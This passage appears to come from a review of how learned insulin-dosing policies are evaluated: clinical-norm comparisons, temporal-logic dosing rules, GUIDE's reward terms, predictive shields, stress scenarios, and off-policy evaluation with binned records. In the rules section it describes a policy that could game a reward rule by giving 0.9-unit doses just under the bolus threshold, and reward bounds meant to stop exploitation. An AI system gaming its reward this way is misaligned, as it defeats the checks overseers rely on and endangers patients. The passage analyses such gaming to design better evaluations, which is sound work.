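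The two distances also suit insulin poorly, because neither depends on how far apart two doses are. If the trusted policy always gives 1 unit in some situation, a policy that always gives 2 units and one that always gives 10 are both at the maximum distance from it. The earth mover's distance would be better. It is the average number of units by which one policy's doses would have to shift to match the other's, so it would be 1 for the policy that gives 2 units and 9 for the one that gives 10. None of these measures shows whether a policy gives too much insulin or too little, so the evaluator has to record the direction separately.

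### Is a departure evidence of a fault?

The case for comparing doses with norms rests on a short argument:

Premise 1: Clinical norms encode knowledge about safety.

Premise 2: Reward and glucose metrics miss some harms.

Conclusion: If a policy scores well but departs from the norm, the departure is evidence of a fault that the scores have missed.

The second premise is secure, because time in range doesn't detect surplus insulin that a patient offsets with sugar. The first holds for only some parts of a norm. Subtracting insulin on board protects against a known danger, but the choice between 450 and 500 mostly sets a starting point. Recorded doses reflect both clinicians' knowledge and their habits, and the record alone doesn't show which led them to give nearly 6 units an hour at 140 mg/dL.

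Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if faulty policies depart from the norm more often than sound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 high-scoring policies have a hidden fault, and that 9 of those 10 depart from the norm. If 45 of the 90 sound policies also depart because they have found better ways to dose, a departure raises the chance of a fault only from 10 percent to 17 percent (9 in 54). If just 5 of the sound policies depart, the chance is 64 percent (9 in 14). A departure is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault when the norm is a rule that almost every good policy would follow than when it is a convention.

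A policy that only matches clinicians can't improve on them, so closeness to recorded doses shouldn't be the goal. Clinicians in the GLUCOSE data left nearly half of the patients with at least one reading above 180 mg/dL, and copying them perfectly would reproduce those results. Expert review is less limited in this way, since Wang and colleagues' panel preferred the policy's plans to the treating physicians' in most comparisons. A policy has to differ from clinicians somewhere to improve on them, but that doesn't justify any particular departure, because most ways of differing make the treatment worse.

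Clinical norms also suit people who dose a few times a day. A person might take 7 units at once for lunch, while a pump algorithm can give 3 units, monitor glucose and add the other 4 over the next 40 minutes. A dose-by-dose comparison would make the algorithm's first dose look 4 units too low and every later one too high, even though the totals match within the hour. An evaluator can compare totals over two or three hours instead. The principle behind the formula matters even more for an algorithm, because it can give insulin 288 times a day and so has far more opportunities to stack doses than a person does.

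The hardest objection to answer is that a patient whose glucose stays in range for years, with few lows, has little reason to care whether an endocrinologist finds the doses odd. An evaluator who puts outcomes first would therefore accept a policy on its results and examine the doses only if something went wrong, while one who puts behaviour first would want the doses to make clinical sense before trusting the results.

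Good trial results support judging a dosing system by its outcomes first. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses set by an AI system or by senior physicians. Time in range was 76.4 percent with the system and 73.6 percent with the physicians. The confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to +8.0 percentage points, excluded the 6-point loss that the team had defined in advance as unacceptable. After such a result, it would be a weak objection that the system's doses differ from some formula.

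But the trial lasted only five days and took place in specialist wards with standard meals. Physicians also reviewed the system's 760 recommendations and adopted 752. The outcomes therefore depended on both the system and the physicians' check of its doses, and the eight rejected recommendations might have included the most harmful ones.

Most learned policies for type 1 diabetes have outcomes only from a simulator, not from patients. Once long trials have measured outcomes in people like the eventual users, those outcomes should take priority over the doses. Until then, the doses are some of the best evidence about what a policy would do in situations the simulator leaves out.

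### Review or rejection

When a policy's doses stray too far from the clinical norm, an evaluator can either reject the policy automatically or start a review and pass it if the reviewers find a good reason for the doses. Applied to people, automatic rejection would fail most of the physicians in Nimri and colleagues' survey, who differed from one another at more than half the points. It would also count GLUCOSE's smaller doses at 140 mg/dL as errors, although they fit the guideline.

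In general, a departure from clinical norms should trigger a review. But a few departures are so hard to justify that the developer should have to prove they are appropriate, such as a large correction dose while a meal's worth of insulin is still active, or extra insulin while glucose is below 70 mg/dL and still falling. Even clinicians who disagree about a carbohydrate ratio would probably agree about these cases.

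Reviewing every flagged dose is impractical. If 5 percent of five-minute doses triggered a review, a test with 30 patients over ten days would produce 4,320 cases. Evaluators can group these by situation, such as large doses at night with no recent meal, and have clinicians review a few from each group. The clinicians should first see only the information available to the policy when it chose the dose, because a lucky outcome can make a reckless dose look reasonable. They should also state what would have to be true of the patient to justify the dose. Evaluators can then change that condition in the simulator and check whether the policy still gives the insulin.

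## Dosing rules and stress scenarios

An evaluator can write rules against doses that almost any clinician would reject, then have a program search the dose log for violations. Each rule pairs a context, such as low and falling glucose, with an action the policy must take or avoid. Checking a rule doesn't require clinicians to agree on the correct dose, so it avoids much of the disagreement between them.

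### Writing rules and counting violations

Two rules for the person in the worked bolus example might be:

Rule A: always (glucose below 100 mg/dL ∧ glucose falling ⟹ no bolus)

Rule B: always (at least 1.5 units on board ∧ no food in the past hour ⟹ no bolus)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⟹ means "implies". In these rules, a bolus is any dose of 1 unit or more, and glucose is "falling" if it is lower than it was 15 minutes earlier. Insulin on board counts only boluses. In this invented log, about 12 percent of the active insulin disappears every half hour.

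| Time | Glucose, mg/dL | Food eaten now, g | Units on board before dose | Bolus, units | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 210, rising | 0 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 15:30 | 212, rising | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | B |
| 16:00 | 190, falling | 0 | 3.3 | 1 | B |
| 16:30 | 150, falling | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | None |
| 17:00 | 98, falling | 0 | 3.4 | 1 | A and B |
| 17:30 | 62, falling | 20 | 3.9 | 0 | None |
| 18:00 | 95, rising | 60 | 3.4 | 6 | None |

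Rule A's context occurs twice, and the policy breaks the rule once. Rule B's context occurs four times, and the policy breaks the rule three times. The number of contexts matters as much as the number of violations. A policy that leaves glucose at 250 mg/dL all day can't break Rule A because its context never occurs, and a pump that never delivers insulin passes both rules. A rule that requires an action would catch these cases. For example, if glucose has been above 250 mg/dL for an hour with little insulin on board, the policy must deliver insulin within 30 minutes.

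Neither rule catches the largest error in the log. At 18:00 the policy gives 6 units for a 60 g dinner while 3.4 units are still active. The standard formula gives 6 − 0.6 − 3.4 = 2 units. Rule A doesn't apply because glucose is rising, and Rule B doesn't apply because the person is eating.

### Deriving rules from hazards

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a more systematic way to find such rules. It divides the patient's possible states into hazardous, desirable and possibly hazardous. In a possibly hazardous state, the patient will come to harm without corrective action, but at least one action can still bring them back to safety. A control action is unsafe if it puts the patient in a possibly hazardous state and a hazardous state follows while the action can still have an effect.

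Analysts and clinicians first list the hazards and the measurable variables related to them. They then go through the combinations of context and action and mark those that could lead to a hazard. Each marked combination becomes a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time:

always (φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₘ ⟹ not u)

Each φ compares one variable with a threshold, and u is the action. Rules A and B have this form. A corresponding template for required actions sets a time limit for making the correction once the patient enters the context.

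The thresholds need to differ between patients. For example, 1.5 units of insulin on board lowers glucose by about 60 mg/dL in the person from the worked example, but by about 155 mg/dL in the virtual nine-year-old from Fox and colleagues' study. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit the thresholds to data. They inject faults into a simulated controller, collect the runs that end in a hazard, and place each threshold as close as possible to those runs while keeping all of them inside the rule's context. The fitted rule can still miss a hazard that none of the injected faults produced.

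They tested the resulting monitors on 20 simulated patients with two controllers. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards caught, was up to 1.4 times that of the comparison monitors. When the monitor also corrected the doses, it prevented 54 percent of hazards.

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) later combined rules with a neural network that predicts the patient's future states. If the network predicts a hazard, the program plans a path back to the target range and replaces the controller's doses. The combined system prevented 92.8 percent of hazards in simulation, compared with 50.9 percent for rules alone and 52.7 percent for learned methods alone. Simpler systems shut off the pump when they detect a fault, but Zhou and colleagues object that this interrupts normal treatment.

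These results apply to temporary faults and attacks on the controller, and both studies assume that the sensor readings are correct or that another program has already caught any errors. A learned policy that routinely doses badly is a different problem, because the monitor would have to correct it every day. The success rate also depends on how a hazard is defined. *KnowSafe* counts any glucose above 180 mg/dL as hazardous, whereas the consensus targets allow glucose to be above that level for up to a quarter of the day.

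### A test, a filter or a reward term

An evaluator can use Rule B as a test by counting its violations in a finished log. A pump can use it as a filter by blocking any dose that would break it. A developer can include it in the reward by subtracting points for each violation during training. A count of zero violations means something different in each use, even though the rule's wording is the same.

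If a policy avoids repeat corrections even though nothing in training discouraged them, that is some evidence that it has learned to account for active insulin. When a filter blocks repeat corrections, zero violations shows only that the filter works, because the policy may still have output many doses that would have stacked insulin. An evaluator therefore needs a log of the doses the policy output as well as those the pump delivered.

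Including a rule in the reward will probably make the policy break it less often, whether the policy has learned the reason for the rule or just its wording. For example, a policy could learn to give 0.9 units every five minutes, just under the 1-unit threshold for a bolus. It could then deliver 3.6 units in 15 minutes without breaking Rule B, but the patient would be no safer. Training on the rule may well have improved the dosing, but fewer violations are no longer independent evidence of that.

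The usual reply is to hold some rules back from training. A limit on total insulin in any half hour without food would expose the 0.9-unit habit, provided the developer hadn't also trained on that limit. Holding back situations also helps; a developer might train only on daytime corrections and then test the rule overnight.

This reply seems right, but it restores only some of the independence. A held-back rule that only changes Rule B's threshold from 1.5 units to 1.6 is almost the same test. The evidence also weakens each time a developer sees the held-back results and retrains, because the rule then influences which policy the developer keeps. It is safer for someone outside the development team to choose the final rules and run them once.

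### Rules as reward terms in GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) includes several kinds of behavioural rules in its reward. Its policy advises people who already use automated insulin delivery. Once an hour it recommends doing nothing, eating 5 to 50 g of carbohydrate or injecting 2 to 15 units of insulin, and it chooses the five-minute slot for the action. A neural network trained on each person's records simulates the patient by predicting the next hour of glucose.

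Each five-minute glucose reading earns up to 100 points, with the maximum at 125 mg/dL and zero at 70 and 180. The reward subtracts 7 points for each mg/dL below 70 and 2 for each mg/dL above 180. A reading of 54 therefore scores the same as one of 236. The rules add or subtract points in five groups:

| Group | What the rules consider | Coefficient α |
|---|---|---|
| Meals | Glucose and time since the last meal | 5–200 |
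| Insulin | Glucose, its trend and recent meals | 10–2,000 |
| Sleep | Actions while the person is asleep | 50–100 |
| Stability | Keeping glucose steady when it is already in a safe range | 50 |
| Repetition | Repeated advice to eat or inject | 1,000 |

Each rule contributes:

ψ = clip(α × f, L, U)

Here f measures something such as the time since the last meal, and the clip function keeps the result between a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Khamesian and colleagues include the bounds partly to stop the policy from exploiting the reward. Suppose a rule gave a bonus for eating that grew as glucose fell. Without an upper bound, a policy might let glucose fall further to get a larger bonus. The bound limits how much the policy can get from the rule in one hour, but not how often it can get the bonus. The repetition penalty could help limit how often.

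Bounding penalties also has a drawback, because once a mistake incurs the maximum penalty under a rule, a worse one loses no more points under that rule. If an 8-unit bolus at low glucose already incurs the maximum penalty, only the glucose part of the reward discourages increasing it to 15 units.

Khamesian and colleagues say that the coefficients keep glucose as the dominant objective. A perfect hour earns 12 × 100 = 1,200 glucose points, while the insulin and repetition coefficients reach 2,000 and 1,000, so whether glucose dominates depends on the scale of f and on the bounds. Their list of reward parameters doesn't give values for the bounds. They also report no experiment with the rules or bounds removed, so readers can't tell how much either changed the advice.

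### GUIDE's results and the similarity score

The best of the five learning methods was a form of conservative Q-learning, which trains on a fixed set of simulated records and gives lower estimates to actions missing from those records. The table shows averages for 25 people. The random and learned policies ran in the simulator, while the history comes from real life.

| | % in range | % below 70 mg/dL | Coefficient of variation, % |
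|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 85.5 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Random actions | 61.8 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| Recorded history | 77.4 | 1.4 | 29.1 |

Khamesian and colleagues present the history as context rather than a direct comparison. That caution matters because even the random policy produced steadier glucose than the people had in real life, so the simulator probably leaves out much of the normal variation.

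The simulator may also respond too weakly to insulin. If the random policy chooses each type of action a third of the time and picks sizes evenly, it injects about 68 units a day. It also adds 220 g of carbohydrate in snacks to the roughly 195 g in main meals. By the worked example's ratio, that food needs about 42 units. A surplus of 26 units a day would put a real person in serious danger, yet the simulated people spent 5.9 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL. The glucose network learned from ordinary patient records, which can mislead a model about insulin's effect, as Kushner and colleagues showed.

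The averages also don't show how widely results varied between people. Time in range had a standard deviation of 19.9 points under the learned policy, compared with 11.5 in the historical data, and four of the 25 people stayed below the 70 percent target. All the simulated results assume that people follow every recommendation exactly.

Khamesian and colleagues went beyond glucose by comparing the policy's advice with each person's past behaviour. They summarised both as six numbers: how often the person ate and injected, the average sizes, and the average gaps between meals and between boluses. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

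cosine similarity = (x · y) ÷ (‖x‖ × ‖y‖)

x describes the policy and y the person, and a score of 1 means their numbers are in exactly the same proportions. The mean score was 0.87 for the 24 people with complete data, and 18 of them scored above 0.8. Khamesian and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy's behaviour is plausible.

The score is poor at detecting dangerous doses, though. Suppose someone eats three times a day, averaging 60 g of carbohydrate per meal, and injects five times a day, averaging 5 units per bolus, with average gaps of 5 hours between meals and 4.8 hours between injections. If a policy doubled every bolus, raising the average to 10 units, and changed nothing else, the cosine similarity would still be 0.997, because the 60 g dominates the calculation. Rescaling the six numbers first would help, but the article doesn't mention doing this.

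The relative differences are more informative. The six numbers differed from the person's own by 84 percent on average. Khamesian and colleagues call this a moderate difference in magnitude, but an insulin dose 84 percent above a safe one could be a severe overdose. A clinician would want to see the difference in bolus size reported separately, including whether the bolus was larger or smaller than the person's own.

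### Penalties and blocks in a 2026 test bed

The test bed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses rules in both the reward and the simulator. The policy recommends boluses and meals every five minutes. The simulator rejects a bolus if the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, if less than an hour has passed since the last bolus, or if the patient has already had eight that day.

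The reward subtracts 0.01 for a bolus within 30 minutes of the last one. It also discourages stacking by subtracting:

0.03 × (insulin on board − 3.5)

One penalty applies to any bolus given with more than 3.5 units of insulin on board. Another applies to more than eight boluses a day. If the penalties apply only to boluses the patient receives, the 30-minute and daily penalties never take effect, because the simulator has already blocked the boluses they would penalise.

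The stacking penalty is also small compared with the penalty for doing nothing at high glucose, which is 0.005 points for each mg/dL above 180. Suppose glucose is 250 mg/dL and 6.5 units of insulin are active. Waiting loses 0.35 points. A 2-unit bolus loses 0.105, of which 0.09 is for stacking and 0.015 is for using insulin and intervening. On these terms alone, a bolus scores better than waiting as long as fewer than about 14.7 units are active.

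The reward relies on a forecast. It compares the predicted risk over the next two hours with and without the proposed action, and this term can easily outweigh the others. But low glucose in the third hour doesn't count against the dose in this comparison. The 3.5-unit threshold is also the same for adults and children, although 3.5 units could lower the glucose of the nine-year-old in Fox and colleagues' study by about 360 mg/dL.

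The hour-long block can also hide overly frequent bolus requests. If a policy requested a bolus every five minutes, the patient would receive at most one an hour with the block, but could receive 12 an hour on a pump without it.

### Good training figures, unseen patients

The researchers tested eight algorithms designed to maximise reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The limit applies to the average cost during training, whereas Thomas and colleagues limit the chance of returning a policy that makes lows worse. For each algorithm, the researchers trained one policy for each combination of three diabetes groups (type 1, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient, then tested it on other patients for seven simulated days without retraining.

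The table shows time in range averaged over all groups, then the gain on unseen patients from a predictive shield, a program that screens the policy's actions before they reach the patient.

| Algorithm | Training patient, % in range | Unseen patients, % in range | Shield gain, type 1 | Shield gain, type 2 with pump | Shield gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
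| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

The researchers cite a time in range above 80 percent and a glucose risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. Every algorithm except PCPO met both on the training patients, but none met either on unseen patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for the seven that had trained well, and PCPO's was already low.

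The unseen-patient figures for those seven are still above the 70 percent consensus target, so a reader who saw only these figures would have little reason to suspect a problem. Some of the loss may also come from the new patients being harder to treat. Training policies directly on those patients would show how much improvement is possible.

### What shielding recovered

The predictive shield uses a neural network to forecast glucose for up to two hours after each of the policy's most likely actions. It makes an action less probable if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper limit. When glucose is under 60, it favours rescue carbohydrate and discourages boluses. Between 60 and 80, it does not intervene, because small forecasting errors in that range had caused needless corrections.

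*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* highlights gains of 13 to 14 points for two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, in type 2 diabetes with a pump. The gains in type 1 were smaller. The paper gives their average as 6.08 points, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved, but the average over all eight is 4.5.

With the three diabetes groups weighted equally, shielding brought CPO, CRPO, PPO-Lag and RCPO back to roughly their time in range on the training patients, or above it. CUP and FOCOPS, which had the highest time in range on the training patients, still ended 8 to 10 points below that level with the shield. Among patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, shielding also made glucose more variable for three algorithms, raising the coefficient of variation by 4 to 5 points.

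The shield comes with a guarantee. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε at some point in the forecast period with probability at most α, then for any action that passes the check:

Pr(lowest glucose ≥ 70 mg/dL) ≥ 1 − α

The shield needs a threshold of 70 + ε, so a threshold of 80 allows for an overestimate of 10 mg/dL. The researchers set this margin at about twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error of 4.42 mg/dL. But in a separate test on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, the mean absolute error was 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. All three averages exceed the margin, and for a child α could be large enough to make the guarantee almost worthless.

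The shield penalizes the actions it flags rather than forbidding them, by subtracting 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of their relative probability. If a policy were 99.9 percent certain of a bad dose and only that dose were penalized, a penalty of 5 would still let the policy choose it 87 percent of the time. A penalty of 15 would reduce that chance to almost zero.

The researchers also compared the predictive shield with a filter made of fixed rules, modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps:

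| Context | Action |
|---|---|
| Glucose below 70 mg/dL | Force rescue carbohydrate and block boluses |
| Glucose below 100 mg/dL and falling | Block boluses |
| Glucose above 250 mg/dL and less than 2 units on board | Force a correction bolus |

This filter often made control worse than using no filter. The researchers explain that forced corrections overshot and caused lows, which triggered forced carbohydrate and then another high. The fixed limit of 2 units probably contributed. In Fox and colleagues' nine-year-old, 1.9 active units could lower glucose from 250 to about 54, but the filter would still force another dose.

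The rule that required insulin caused the trouble. Blocking a bolus when glucose is 98 mg/dL and falling can also do harm, but that harm usually develops slowly, and the pump can give the insulin later. Because the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, a rule that forces a dose needs much better information about the patient.

Forced carbohydrate can mask overdosing, so evaluators should report how often the shield intervened and how much sugar it prescribed, alongside time in range.

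### Stress scenarios in an earlier study

A rule can reveal bad dosing only in situations that occur in the log. A stress scenario changes the test conditions to create situations that an ordinary simulated day might not include. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023), in *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control*, ran one of the earlier sets of stress scenarios for a learned policy. Their scores are now dated, but the design is still useful.

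The policies learned to dose insulin for 30 virtual patients in simglucose from about 208 days of simulated records, made by a PID controller with random variation added to its doses. The most consistent method was TD3-BC, a version of TD3 that discourages doses unlike those in the records. It controlled only basal insulin, while a formula calculated the boluses. In the main comparison, time in range rose from 61.6 percent with the PID controller to 65.3 percent with TD3-BC, a gain of about 53 minutes a day. Time below range was 0.4 percent with the PID controller and 0.2 percent with TD3-BC.

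Emerson and colleagues then introduced common problems:

| Scenario | Design | TD3-BC compared with PID |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized meal boluses | Carbohydrate overestimated by 20 or 40 percent on average | Better time in range throughout; 0.6 points less time below range at 40 percent |
| Irregular meals | Standard deviation of mealtimes set at 0, 30 or 60 minutes | At least 3.7 points more time in range |
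| Sensor compression | Readings up to 30 mg/dL too low for up to half an hour, once or twice a day | At least 5.9 points more time in range |
| Missing readings | No data for up to half an hour, once or twice a day | At least 2.8 points more time in range |

Compression errors happen when something presses on the sensor, for example when a person sleeps on it. The sensor then reports a false low.

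With oversized boluses, time in range rose under both methods as the overestimates grew, because the extra insulin reduced the peaks after meals. The extra insulin also made lows more likely. An evaluator looking only at time in range would have judged the oversized boluses an improvement.

The learned policy's time in range fell by 7.3 points when data were missing, so the missing data harmed it more than its lead over the PID controller suggests. Emerson and colleagues filled each gap with the target glucose value, and they suspect the policy couldn't distinguish this from a real reading. A patient with a glucose of 60 mg/dL during a gap would have appeared to be exactly on target.

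The sensor and bolus errors each went in only one direction. The tests used falsely low sensor readings, which normally lead a controller to give less insulin, so the immediate risk is high glucose. Falsely high readings would be a harder test because they could cause an overdose. The tests also left out underestimated meals. Because TD3-BC controlled only basal insulin, the tests couldn't show how a policy that gives its own boluses would respond.

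The policies' training records probably also included these problems. Emerson and colleagues suggest that very regular mealtimes left too little variety in the training records, which implies that they trained a separate policy for each mealtime setting. If they did the same for the other scenarios, the tests show that a policy can learn to handle an error that was in its training records, but not how it would respond to an error it wasn't trained on.

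### Choosing scenarios

A scenario set should include errors in both directions, and each scenario should specify what to look for in the doses. A reasonable starting set would be:

| Disturbance | What to check in the doses |
|---|---|
| The user announces a meal but doesn't eat it | The policy cuts back insulin when the expected rise doesn't come |
| A regular snack doesn't happen | The policy gives no dose in advance |
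| The user eats sugar to treat a low | The policy gives no bolus for the rise that follows |
| The sensor reads too high | The policy doesn't keep adding corrections |
| The sensor reads too low | The policy resumes insulin once readings recover, without an oversized catch-up dose |
| Readings are missing | The policy gives no large dose based on an old or invented reading |
| The pump's tubing is blocked, then replaced | The policy doesn't respond to the earlier failure with an overdose |
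| Insulin acts more strongly after exercise | Doses fall before glucose does |

The evaluator should vary each disturbance's size and time of day, and keep some versions out of training. It should also test combinations, because a policy might cope with a false high or a missed snack alone but overdose when they happen together.

The number of scenarios grows quickly when disturbances are combined. Eight disturbances, each in three sizes and at four times of day, make 96 scenarios. Pairing different disturbances makes 4,032 scenarios, which would take about 121,000 one-day runs to test on 30 virtual patients. Fox and colleagues simulated 90,000 days for each method, so testing every pair once is feasible. Testing every group of three would take about 2.9 million runs.

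Even a very large set of scenarios would leave out anything the simulator can't represent. Emerson and colleagues note that their simulator omits stress, activity and illness, and that they can't guarantee what the policy would do in any given situation. The 2026 test bed adds exercise to its simulated patients, but its policies can see the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Its researchers warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the shield's forecasts wrong.

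Passing a scenario set is much weaker evidence than failing one. A single run in which the policy stacks 10 units after a false high glucose reading shows that it can do so. A thousand clean runs limit the failure rate only for disturbances drawn in the same way from the same list. People usually build that list from problems they already know about, so the runs can't be used to estimate the failure rate for problems they didn't think of.

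## Policies learned from patient records, where reward is an estimate

Many researchers train dosing policies on records of past treatment, a method called offline reinforcement learning, because learning by trial and error would mean giving patients some bad doses. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, which trained its policies on virtual patients, rules out such experiments on people and suggests learning from recorded glucose readings and doses instead.

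Researchers can't simply run the resulting policy to see how it scores. If a nurse gave 2 units at three o'clock, the record shows the glucose reading that followed, but not what it would have been after 4 units. Researchers therefore have to estimate the policy's cumulative reward from records of someone else's dosing, which is called off-policy evaluation. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* includes a review of 50 offline studies in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their policies in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 used only historical data.

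### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the new policy would have. For each decision, the evaluator divides the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that the clinicians would give it:

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's state at decision t, aₜ is the recorded dose, π is the new policy and b is the clinicians' behaviour. The evaluator multiplies the ratios for all of a patient's decisions, multiplies that patient's total reward by the result, and averages over patients:

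estimated reward = average of (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T) × G

G is the patient's total reward and T is the number of decisions. The estimate is right on average if clinicians sometimes gave each dose that the new policy might give, but it can vary greatly from one set of patients to another. Suppose clinicians give the recorded dose half the time and the new policy would give it 60 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.2. If that happens at each of 24 hourly decisions, the patient's weight is 1.2²⁴, or about 80. If the ratio is 0.8 at every decision, the weight is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005. The first patient counts as much as nearly 17,000 patients like the second, although the clinicians and the new policy never differed much in how likely they were to give the recorded dose.

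A policy that always returns one dose has a worse problem, because the ratio is zero whenever the clinicians gave a different dose. GLUCOSE, for instance, matched clinicians exactly 27.3 percent of the time in its internal test set. If those matches were independent, the chance of 24 matches in a row would be about 3 in 100 trillion.

The records also don't contain the probability that a clinician would choose each dose, so the evaluator has to estimate it with a model of clinicians' behaviour. If those estimates were off by 5 percent in the same direction at each of 24 decisions, the resulting weight would be about three times too large or too small.

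### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids multiplying ratios. It trains a network, Q(s, a), to estimate the total reward that follows if a patient in state s receives dose a and the new policy chooses every dose after that. Training goes like this:

1. Take a recorded step: the state s, the dose a, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Look up the dose that the new policy would give in s′, and use the current network to estimate its value.
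3. Set the target to r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)), where γ is the discount factor, and adjust the network so that Q(s, a) moves towards it.
4. Repeat over all the recorded steps many times, so that information about later rewards works its way back to earlier decisions.
5. Feed in each patient's first state, with the dose the new policy would give, and average the results.

Suppose a clinician gave 2 units at 200 mg/dL. An hour later the reading was 170, and the step earned a reward of 3. At 170 the new policy would give 1 unit, and the network's current value estimate for that dose is 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the recorded dose is 3 + 0.99 × 50 = 52.5.

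The value of 50 is the weak point. The records show what happened after a dose of 1 unit at 170 mg/dL if clinicians often gave it, but if they never did, the network has to extrapolate, and any error carries back into the estimates for earlier steps. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because a policy trained on the same records may prefer the doses whose value a network tends to overestimate.

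### Staying close to recorded doses

The main offline training methods are meant to keep a policy away from doses for which the records contain little data. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the dose the clinician gave, without using reward. It therefore can't exploit a faulty reward, but it also isn't designed to improve on the clinicians' dosing.

GUIDE used a form of conservative Q-learning, which does take reward into account. This method lowers the estimated value of doses that rarely occur in the records, so the policy chooses an untested dose only if it looks much better than the usual ones.

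Batch-constrained Q-learning restricts the choice of dose more directly. One network learns to generate doses like those recorded for similar states, and a second network selects the one with the highest estimated value. If the records contain no 10-unit dose at 90 mg/dL, the first network should rarely generate one.

TD3-BC, the method that Emerson and colleagues used for basal insulin, combines reward with imitation. It chooses the policy that maximises the average of:

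λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

The first term favours doses with a high estimated value, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded dose a. The weight λ sets the balance between them. A dose above the recorded one gets the same penalty as a dose equally far below it, even when glucose is low.

These restrictions probably prevent the more extreme degenerate strategies. A policy is unlikely to learn to save money by withholding insulin for weeks if no one in the records was treated that way. But it also learns the dosing habits in the records. If people usually dosed late after meals, an early dose departs from the data. Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, found that batch-constrained Q-learning gave noisier doses than TD3-BC, which they attribute to its generating network reproducing the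 variability of the recorded insulin. Staying close to the data at each decision also doesn't prevent a small difference from building up over a day, as Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments showed.

### What happens when researchers regularise the timing

Staying close to the data helps only if the data represent what clinicians did. Hospital staff measure glucose and change insulin at irregular times, but most learning programs are designed for evenly spaced decisions, so researchers often average records into fixed intervals called bins. In the review, 43 of the 50 studies used data resampled this way or similarly.

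*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* first examined real intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, covering 12,238 patients on insulin infusions, and found 39,342 cases in which a high reading preceded an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. If glucose reaches 260 mg/dL at 2:10 and a nurse raises the infusion at 2:24, hourly bins put both events between 2:00 and 3:00. Researchers pair that bin's insulin with the average glucose from the previous hour, so that they don't explain a dose using readings taken after it. The reading of 260 then appears in the next step, as if the extra insulin had caused it.

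Even with one-hour bins, this reversal affected more than 70 percent of paired readings and adjustments, and wider bins made it more common. The delay would predict about that rate, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same clock hour 77 percent of the time if their timing is random. A policy trained on such records could learn that insulin raises glucose. Averaging also hides extremes, since readings of 55, 120 and 185 mg/dL become a single value of 120.

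The researchers then ran a simulated trial, where they could measure a policy's actual performance. They used 30 virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, 18 for training and 6 each for validation and testing. To generate the records, they used a policy trained with PPO as a stand-in for a reasonably competent clinician. It set the insulin rate at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They then trained policies on these records with three methods: behaviour cloning, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, which estimates values using only the doses in the data. They did 50 training runs of each method on each version of the data.

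| Records used for training | What the processing did | Live performance | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Kept each decision's real duration | Both Q-learning methods clearly beat the stand-in clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Interpolated | Split each decision into separate 10-minute decisions | Only implicit Q-learning beat the stand-in, and modestly | Fairly accurate |
| Binned, 2 hours | Averaged readings and doses over two hours | No method beat the stand-in | Far too high |
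| Binned, 4 hours | Averaged readings and doses over four hours | Every method did worse than the stand-in, and up to 60 percent worse than with unprocessed records | Far too high |

For the binned data, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) predicted rewards 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. FQE used the same distorted records that the policies were trained on, so doses that seemed to work in those records also seemed to work in the evaluation. The failure was specific to binning, since FQE gave reasonable estimates for the policies trained on interpolated records, even though those policies performed poorly.

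The behaviour-cloning results show that a policy trained to copy clinicians can still be unsafe. With a policy trained on binned records, nearly every two-day run ended early, with glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dL. Binning had changed the timing in the records, so the policy learned to give doses in situations where the stand-in clinician had never given them.

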